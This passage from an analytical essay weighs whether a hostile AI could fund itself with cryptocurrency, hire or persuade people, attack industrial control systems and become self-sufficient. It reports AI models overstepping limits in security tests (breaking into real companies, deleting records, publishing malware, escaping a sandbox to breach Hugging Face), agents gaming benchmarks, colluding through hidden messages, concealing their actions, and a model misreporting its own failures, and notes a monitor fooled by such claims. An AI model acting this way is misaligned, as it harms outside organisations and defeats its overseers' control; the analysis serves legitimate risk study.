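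Newer tests still show large gaps. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to be extremely hard, covering valuable fields such as chip design, finance, law and trading. On 2 November 2026 the best model scored just 12 percent on it, though a model with a low score could still earn money from simpler work.

Epoch AI's test of models on its own work is more representative of an ordinary office. The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and study design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, as Mantell and Stewart describe, and got one attempt at each task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one experiment, one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,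 set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

The scores rose within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

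A model that meets 82 percent of the requirements may earn nothing, because a client may not pay for a report with one serious error. Income can therefore stay near zero while quality improves, then rise quickly once whole jobs begin to pass. Basic chart-making has already reached that point. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

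AI systems already earn a great deal for companies that supply the judgment the systems lack. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Sales per salesperson and code per person both rose. But people had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An AI trying to support itself would have no staff to catch its mistakes. A hostile AI inside a company would have less trouble, because the company would already be paying its running costs and would leave much of its output unread.

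### Money without a legal identity

Banks have to check who their customers are, so an AI, which has no passport and is not a legal person, cannot open an account in its own name. Cryptocurrency removes this obstacle, because anyone or anything that can generate a cryptographic key can have an address that receives and sends money. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that no central authority on such a network can generally freeze an account or reverse a payment.

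An agent can also use smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a shared record of transactions) that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Two strangers can use one to exchange digital work for payment on delivery, without having to trust each other or go to court. For an AI that cannot sue anyone, this may be the only way to enforce a bargain.

Agents have already made and lost large sums in cryptocurrency. One, Terminal of Truths, received a wallet containing a novelty token and promoted it until the holding was worth more than $1 million. Another, Lobstar Wilde, tried to send someone a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker used hidden commands to make a third, AIxbt, send $100,000. The rules that stop a bank or government from taking back an agent's money also stop the agent from recovering it after a mistake or theft.

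Authorities have more control where cryptocurrency meets the ordinary economy. Exchanges that convert it into dollars often have to identify their customers, as do many companies that hold keys for users. Stablecoins are tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, and their issuers can freeze them. Marino and Juels point out that enforcement is patchy and that money launderers still evade it. These checks would therefore slow an AI down and sometimes catch it, but not reliably stop it.

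Buying physical things is harder for an AI than moving money. A smart contract cannot confirm a delivery without outside information. If a supplier takes the payment and sends nothing, the AI has no legal claim of its own. It also cannot sign a lease or own a warehouse, and sellers of hazardous materials or specialised machinery may want to know who the buyer is. A person or company could do all this on the AI's behalf, but whoever holds the lease could also shut the AI out of the property.

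### Workers, sympathisers and conspirators

In his Understanding AI essay, Lee raised his doubts about human helpers in response to two well-known claims. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligent AI would be extraordinarily good at social manipulation, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said that AI would learn manipulation from people. Lee replied that an AI would need long-term co-conspirators. However, many kinds of help take much less commitment.

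A paid worker need not know that the client is an AI. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Because researchers helped run the test, it is better evidence that the model could deceive someone than that it could act on its own.

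In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop to run in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people to staff the shop. Andon Labs was their legal employer, which again shows how useful a willing company is to an AI.

An AI cannot meet anyone in person, as Lee says, but many employers never meet their contractors either. Photographs are also a weak safeguard. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, adults in the United States correctly identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure is only 54 percent, which is close to chance.

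Hiring a hundred people for 2,000 hours a year each at $20 an hour would cost $4 million a year, which is the yearly gain of about 460 copies in the earlier example. The type of work also limits what an AI can hide from the people it hires. A driver can deliver a sealed box without learning what is in it, but a biologist who receives an order for a dangerous virus will probably recognise it.

A hostile AI could spend less money if it persuaded people to help it, and there is now good experimental evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds of the opponent moving towards its position were 81 percent higher than in a debate with a human. Without that information, GPT-4 had no statistically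 clear advantage.

A much larger study found that training a model to persuade matters more than giving it personal information about its audience. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

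People are harder to persuade when their views are firm. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a model that favoured one of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

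People whose opinions an AI has changed may still not help it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured what people did, in experiments with 14,779 participants. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so the earlier studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to how well an AI could recruit people.

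These results are strong evidence against the idea that text from a stranger cannot persuade people. They don't refute Lee, however, because signing a petition takes a few seconds and carries almost no risk. None of the experiments asked people to break the law, keep a secret or go on helping for months, and for ethical reasons no experiment is likely to.

The evidence on whether an AI could recruit knowing conspirators comes from individual cases. Many people have become attached to chatbots since Lee assumed that an AI would have no friends. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and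 it had encouraged him. However, he had begun planning before he started using the chatbot, and guards arrested him before he reached the Queen. His case suggests that an AI could reinforce a dangerous person's plans, which is much easier than recruiting someone who would reliably carry out its own.

A conspiracy also becomes harder to keep secret with each person who joins. If each member has an independent 5 percent chance of giving the plan away in a year, the chance that n members keep it secret for the year is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36 percent for 20 people and less than 1 percent for 100. The 5 percent figure is invented for illustration.

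An AI could hold far more conversations than any human recruiter, so it could find recruits even if almost everyone refused. If one person in 10,000 agreed to join, a million approaches would produce 100 conspirators. But 999,900 people would have refused, and if even one in a thousand of them reported the conversation, the authorities would receive about a thousand reports. An AI that needed human help would have good reason to hire people for ordinary-looking jobs instead, and to tell them as little as possible.

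## Reaching machines and infrastructure through computer networks

An AI that cannot hire people to build machines might use existing ones. Computers control power stations, pipelines and waterworks, and an intruder who gets into the right computer can operate the equipment it controls. An AI can attempt this without a body, money or human help. Criminals often break into company computers, but very few of those intrusions damage anything physical.

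### From intrusion to lasting damage

A utility usually has at least two networks. Its office network carries email, bills and staff records. Its control network, which engineers call operational technology or OT, links the computers that open valves, run pumps and switch circuits. An attacker who wants to do lasting harm normally has to get into the organisation's computers, gain control of equipment, damage something with it, and do so in a way that the owner cannot quickly repair. The chance of managing all this is

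P(lasting damage) = P(entry) × P(control after entry) × P(damage after control) × P(damage outlasts repair)

Suppose an attacker gets into half of its targets, takes control of equipment at a fifth of those, damages it in a fifth of those cases, and defeats the repair crews one time in ten. These invented figures give a success rate of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or two targets in a thousand. A human team might try a dozen targets and achieve nothing, while an AI with many copies could try a thousand, though its failures would give defenders plenty of warning.

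Good passwords, prompt software updates and monitoring keep many attackers out of the office network. The strongest barrier between the office and the equipment is an air gap, meaning no cable or wireless link connects the control network to anything outside. But people still have to carry files and replacement parts across the gap, and these can bring something harmful with them. Many operators have no true air gap because managers want to see live readings from the plant on their office computers.

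An attacker who gets across still has to understand the equipment. Two water companies may use different pumps and program them differently, so a command that does damage at one may do nothing at the other. Safety devices also limit what a bad command can do. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure reaches a set level, whatever commands the computers send. But some safety devices are computers, which makes them easier to attack. In 2017 malicious software got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, though the controllers shut the plant down and nobody was hurt.

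How long the damage lasts depends mostly on whether staff can work without the computers and whether the equipment survives. Staff who can open valves and close switches by hand can often restore service while the computers are still unusable. Working by hand doesn't help if the machine is wrecked. In a 2007 test, American government researchers destroyed a diesel generator using only computer commands. A replacement for a large power transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

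### Three attacks with physical effects

Lee's Understanding AI essay lists the three attacks that his cybersecurity expert considered the most significant of the previous 15 years.

Stuxnet, the worm that hit Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, did the most damage to equipment. It targeted the centrifuges that enriched Iran's uranium, and most analysts believe the American or Israeli government made it. The plant had an air gap, but somebody apparently carried the worm in on a portable drive. Outside analysts estimate that it ruined about a thousand centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching, so the attack slowed the programme without ending it. The attack was also very hard to prepare. The makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and they reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. An AI on a rented server would not have centrifuges to rehearse on.

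In December 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia took control of computers that ran part of the Ukrainian power grid and cut power to about 200,000 people. The attack did not destroy the lines or transformers, and utility workers restored power within hours by bypassing the computers.

In the third case, in 2021, criminals locked up billing computers at Colonial Pipeline, which moves fuel from Texas to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. They never controlled any machinery, but the company shut the pipeline down itself. It stayed closed for about six days, and some states briefly ran short of petrol. An attack on office computers can therefore have physical effects if the owner won't operate without them, but those effects end once the owner decides to restart.

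### If attacks became a hundred times as common

Three major attacks in 15 years is one every five years, so Lee's hundredfold increase would mean 20 a year, each ten times as damaging. Whether they would still be a "nuisance", as he thinks, depends on which of the three attacks is used as the baseline for damage.

If all 20 attacks resembled the Ukrainian blackout but hit ten times as many people, each would leave two million without power. At six hours each, that is 12 million person-hours per attack, or 240 million a year worldwide. Americans alone lose about five hours of power each in a fairly ordinary year, largely because of storms. That adds up to around 1.7 billion person-hours, so on this calculation Lee is right.

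The result is different for attacks like the one on Colonial Pipeline. If seven of the 20 attacks each closed a major fuel pipeline for 60 days instead of six, the closures would total 420 days a year, so on average more than one such pipeline would be closed at any time. Most people would consider that more than a nuisance. But such long closures are unlikely, because Colonial's pumps and pipes still worked. An owner facing a two-month closure would probably start pumping again and sort out billing later, and a government might insist on it.

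Multiplying in this way treats the attacks as separate events, but an attacker might prepare many and launch them together. Suppose 100 sites need specialists to restore them, each job takes a day, and there are enough specialists to work on five sites at a time. If the attacks are spread evenly over a year, each site loses one day, for a total of 100 days. If they all come on the same morning, the specialists need 20 days to restore every site, and the total loss is 1,050 days. The loss is more than ten times as great, although the number of attacks and the initial harm from each are the same. The difference could be larger still, since repair crews also need fuel, telephones and electricity.

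The hackers in Ukraine struck three electricity companies within about half an hour. The timing made little difference to the recovery, because each company had its own crews. Simultaneous attacks cause delays when the victims have to share scarce resources, such as rare experts and spare transformers. Lee's conclusion therefore seems reliable for damage that local staff can undo by hand. It is much less reliable for a simultaneous attack that wrecks equipment with long delivery times, though no publicly known cyberattack has done that.

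Such an attack would require hidden access to many organisations at once, each with different equipment, and defenders who found one intrusion could use it to find the others. In the past it would also have required a large staff of skilled hackers, but AI has started to remove that requirement.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and disclosed in November. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of these and stole private data. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the attackers were working for the Chinese state.

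Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and then stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could have matched. It also made mistakes, inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

The motive was entirely human. The attackers got Claude to do the work by deceiving it about the purpose, and they built the software that directed its attacks. The campaign therefore shows an AI increasing the amount of work a capable organisation can do, but it does not show that an AI could have organised such a campaign. The targets included chemical manufacturers, but the harm that Anthropic describes is data theft, which does not require access to a control system.

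The attackers depended on Anthropic for access to Claude. Anthropic banned their accounts as it found them, but took ten days to establish the extent of the operation. An attacker running an open-weight model on its own server would not risk losing access through such a ban.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several models attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Developers measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. They usually run these tests without the filters that block hacking in the public version, to see what the model can do.

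In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had left the exercise. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Each incident involved a different model:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after finding that it could not abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
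- An internal research model broke into the systems of an unrelated company and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour, and the model used a login from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows that a lack of money can delay an AI without stopping it. The model needed an account on the site and thought that getting one would require a phone number it could not pay for. It looked for funds, including cryptocurrency, but failed to get any. It then found a free alternative and carried on. However, a free substitute is much easier to find for a phone number than for a factory.

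In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated the first three cases it found as closer to an operational failure, in which models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. By September, the company instead thought the models had reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most replays. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the exercise, that copies cooperated, or that the models tried to hide what they had done.

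Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models' rates are still high, although the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The victims' defences did little to stop the intrusions. According to Anthropic's July account, the two organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and the models had mostly exploited basic weaknesses. Anthropic's own monitoring might also have failed. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it treated the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. With those statements removed, it flagged about half.

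Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in a July test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the agent then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had not found this kind of concealment in its four cases. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm. It concluded that the agent had been trying to complete its task and had turned to deception along the way without being instructed to. AISI also thought that several attempts had come close to succeeding and had failed because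 people were vigilant.

OpenAI's models went further than any of these by breaking out of an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents running an internal research model found unknown flaws in the software around them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

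The agents were trying to cheat. Their test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93 percent came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system would require more, so they kept attacking, which did not raise their scores.

These agents found co-conspirators among other copies, although Lee had argued that an AI would struggle to find any. They left messages for one another in a shared software store, even though OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. Greenblatt (2026) reports, from an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, that about 1,200 agents used the store this way between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private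 data, but none of the refusals ended the operation. The agents also got in the way of each other's work.

An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the warning did not reach the people who later handled the security response. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both OpenAI and one of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, call the incident a "warning shot".

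Less is known about Meta's case. In August the company confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security weakness in another company during a test. A statement from CNN, quoted in Willison (2026), attributes the incident to a configuration error by Irregular, the outside testing firm that had also run Anthropic's exercises. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective. Meta compared the model's behaviour to the earlier incidents, which suggests that the model was trying to complete the exercise, but the other developers have given much more evidence for judging motive.

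Google's incident came to light in September, although it had happened in May, again in a test run by Irregular. Gemini was looking for information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Gemini broke into three companies using basic methods and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly took no information. Google treated the incident mainly as a testing failure and said Irregular had since changed its procedures.

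Several of these models were rogue AIs, though they were not trying to cause harm. But a model that can get into a company's servers to find the answer to a test question could use the same skill for a worse purpose, and it would start from whatever computer its developer had put it on.

### How close AI has come to the equipment

In these tests, models that owned nothing repeatedly entered other people's systems and reached servers, databases, passwords and code. None of the exercises gave a model a reason to damage machinery, so the absence of physical damage is weak evidence that the models could not have caused any. The tests also don't show that they could. Breaking into a database takes different knowledge from running a chemical plant, and the tests provide no evidence on how well a model would cope with safety devices or with staff who switched to manual control.

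Among these cases, the closest approach to industrial equipment came in January 2026, when an unknown attacker used Claude against the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, the attacker was stealing data from several Mexican government bodies and had shown no interest in control systems. Inside the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected to the industrial side and identified it as a valuable target, without being prompted to look for one. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever got into the control network.

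Claude worked out within hours what the server was for, although the attacker had shown no real knowledge of industrial systems. Getting from entry to control is difficult partly because an attacker has to understand the target, and the AI supplied some of that understanding. But a login page with a single password stopped the attacker. The utility had no air gap at that point, so a weaker password might have let the attacker through. Even then, the attacker would have had to find a way to do damage with the pumps and get past any safety devices.

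Dragos concluded that it had not seen AI disrupt industrial equipment by itself in any real attack, and that current models made attacks faster but brought no new methods. WaterISAC, the American water industry's security-sharing body, also describes such attacks as "not yet autonomous" in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. Both were judging an attack that took place last winter, before the summer's more capable models came out. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter warning that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure if testing standards did not improve. This fear is reasonable, but there is still no public case of an AI taking over industrial equipment from outside and damaging it.

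An AI sometimes does not have to break in, because the owner of the equipment has already given it control. For example, Anthropic has opened a research preview of a shared standard for letting AI agents operate physical devices safely, and its first users are scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers. At such sites, passwords and air gaps would not keep the AI out, and preventing damage would depend on the limits built into the connection, the safety devices and the people on site.

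## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

An AI that took control of a power station would still depend on people to deliver the station's fuel and replace worn parts. Lee similarly argued that even if an AI could kill everyone with a virus, it would then have no one to run the data centres. The strength of his objection depends on how soon machines could do this work.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a test that imagines every human suddenly died. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could then go on making more copies of itself indefinitely, using only the chips, power stations, factories and robots it already had or could build.

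An AI could fail this test because it lacked either the ability or the equipment. Even if it knew exactly how to run a power grid through robots, it couldn't do so if people had never installed them. Cotra thinks the gap between ability and use would be short, because AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers would race to automate. She expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay them by no more than a couple of years.

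### The chain an AI would have to close

Without people, an AI would first lose electricity. Power stations need fuel, and faults that crews normally fix within hours would go unrepaired, so much of the grid would probably fail within days. Hardware would be the next problem, because no one would replace the fans, pumps, circuit breakers and chips as they wore out. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years.

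Replacing the chips is the hardest part. Robots would have to dig very pure quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. Each step has only a few key suppliers, scattered around the world, and other organisations have found their skills hard to copy. The same factories also depend on mines for copper, lithium and many other materials, and on ships and trucks to carry goods between sites. The robots would need motors, batteries and chips of their own, so they could keep this supply chain running without people only if they could also build more robots.

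Cotra's definition requires growth as well as survival. In Planned Obsolescence, she explains that an AI population could at first run more copies of itself by making its software more efficient. Once it could improve efficiency no further, it would need more chips, buildings and power. Later it would have to replace exhausted mines, cope with pollution from its own industry and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Much of this would take science that nobody has done yet.

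An AI would need to be able to keep itself running without people only if it were to survive human extinction. It would have little need for this ability if it wanted only to cause a blackout, or if it ruled over living people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI without robots could not rule a world without people.

### The two forecasts

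In her 2026 debate with Lee, Cotra said that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within 10 years. In her January post, she had added that it might arrive within five. Lee put the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's forecast draws on his reporting about robots that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He also points to Waymo, whose self-driving taxis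 now work but will take years to replace most human-driven ones because the company needs factories and regulators' approval. He estimates that once someone has a humanoid robot with all the physical abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

These cases are good evidence that a working prototype can take many years to reach wide use, but they are weaker evidence about industries where demand exceeds supply, such as chipmaking. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and software work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee had already said that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about its physical abilities.

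### Robot hands and robot minds

Factories already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that these are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make many existing robots useful, and a hostile AI that could run them well would already have plenty available.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack sensors to record the signals a hand uses, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot on them. She said the usual reply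 is that self-driving cars make up for the weaknesses of cameras with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared.

One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its intelligence is to let a person steer it. If the person can do a job through the robot, the body is good enough for that job and only the intelligence is missing. Students have built crude, fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under human control. This supports Cotra's view for kitchen work, but it is much weaker evidence about splicing cables in a crawl space, one of the jobs Lee worries about.

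Lee concedes that robots may not need good hands. With enough cheap and reliable robots, owners could redesign the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls with experience. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, her forecast is more doubtful.

### Durability and repair

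Lee is just as concerned about how long robots last. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades. If production is steady and nobody repairs broken robots, then

working robots = robots built per year × years each one lasts

Factories making 100 million robots a year would eventually sustain a workforce of a billion if each robot lasted 10 years, but only about 1.9 million if each lasted a week.

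Repairs would help, but without people, robots would have to make them. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 10 hours of another robot's time, the robots spend a tenth of their working hours on repairs. If each repair took more than 100 hours, no number of robots could keep themselves running, because each would need more hours of repair than it could work between breakdowns.

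Robots must also be durable enough to be worth buying. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of one worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. Lee describes a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. It would have saved its owner about $5,000 by then, so it would be worth buying only if the repair cost much less than that. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, told the Global Times for *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a prototype, designing for mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

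For most tasks, Lee expects companies to prefer a simpler robot, perhaps one fixed to the factory floor, and to pay a person to hand it the parts. A company that automates 99 percent of a job this way has little reason to spend heavily on automating the last 1 percent, but an AI trying to survive alone would need that done too. Lee therefore treats humanoid robots as an early indicator. If robotics advances quickly but few companies buy humanoids, people will probably remain essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress, though she concedes that humanoids or something stranger might have to do the remaining work.

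### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge isn't in any manual.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. In an emergency, the AI would have to rely mostly on teaching itself, because nobody could show it what its training had missed. Trial and error takes time and ruins equipment, so it would work better for an AI with spare machines and a stable power supply.

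They also disagree about how profitable it would be to automate chip factories. Lee doubts that a factory would run dramatically faster without its staff, since he supposes machines already do most of the routine work and people are there largely to fix them. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, is preparing to make, and that automation would help build more factories. Collier adds that American efforts to make chips at home keep running short of trained people. These are strong reasons to automate chip factories, but weaker ones to automate the many small suppliers upstream. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work, much as one language model learned coding, essay writing and conversation together.

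### Biological and microscopic machines

An AI may also be able to keep itself running without robots made of steel and plastic. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She suggests that an AI's code might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would replace most of the mines, factories and trucks in the supply chain.

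Lee accepts that living things show self-copying, self-repairing machinery is possible, but the comparison makes him more cautious about robots. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A cut finger heals itself, and no factory product does anything similar. He suspects that matching these abilities would take a different kind of technology and decades of development.

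Neither of them has much evidence here, because the forecast depends almost entirely on how fast a mind far beyond the best human scientists could invent things, and no such mind exists to test. A wide range of dates is reasonable for this route, but slow progress in humanoid robots would do little to rule it out.

### How fast the number of robots could grow

Production of humanoid robots has begun to rise quickly, which makes a rough calculation possible. If output starts at s robots a year and multiplies by g each year, then after n years it is

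s × gⁿ

The round figure of 10,000 humanoids a year that Cotra used in the debate is now out of date. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and projects over 50,000 for the full year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) puts the total at more than 38,000 by the end of September. The table shows how long annual output would take to pass 100 million.

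| Yearly growth | Starting from 10,000 | Starting from 50,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 14 years | 11 years (2037) |
| Tripling | 9 years | 7 years (2033) |

A starting figure five times higher saves only two or three years, so the growth rate matters much more. Errors in the count are considerable, but they also matter much less than the growth rate. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three totals for the first half of 2026: 19,100, more than 22,000, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. If true output were 50% higher than Counterpoint's figure, yearly doubling would reach 100 million only about seven months sooner.

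Output of humanoid robots has recently more than tripled in a year. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* gives two estimates for 2025, roughly 16,000 from Counterpoint and 13,000 from another firm. Forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will grow by nearly 95 percent a year and pass 510,000 in 2030. At that rate, they would reach 100 million in 2038. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a forecast of 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, which is growth of about 70 percent a year. At that rate, shipments would reach 100 million around 2040.

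Existing industry could probably supply the metal for robots. Todd (2025) calculates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that the world's car factories produce about 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year. If they were half as efficient at making robots, they could produce around 840 million a year, at 80 kilograms each. But converting the factories would not be enough, because robots need more chips, rare-earth magnets and batteries per kilogram than cars do. Wartime production offers a rough guide to how fast output could grow. A reader commenting on Todd's piece guesses that output of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. If robot production followed that pattern from 2026, it would reach 100 million a year in 2035 or 2036.

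Some researchers expect much faster growth once robots build robots. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could double about once a year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* counters that people in factories have to build each robot from physical components, so production would lag even if robots' abilities jumped overnight.

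The calculation counts robots regardless of what they can do. According to Counterpoint, over 60 percent of shipments early this year went to entertainment, performance, research and gathering training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, together about 4,000 machines in six months. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, presumably because it classifies uses differently. Lee accepts that production of a good robot would follow a fairly predictable curve, but he doubts that today's machines are an early point on that curve.

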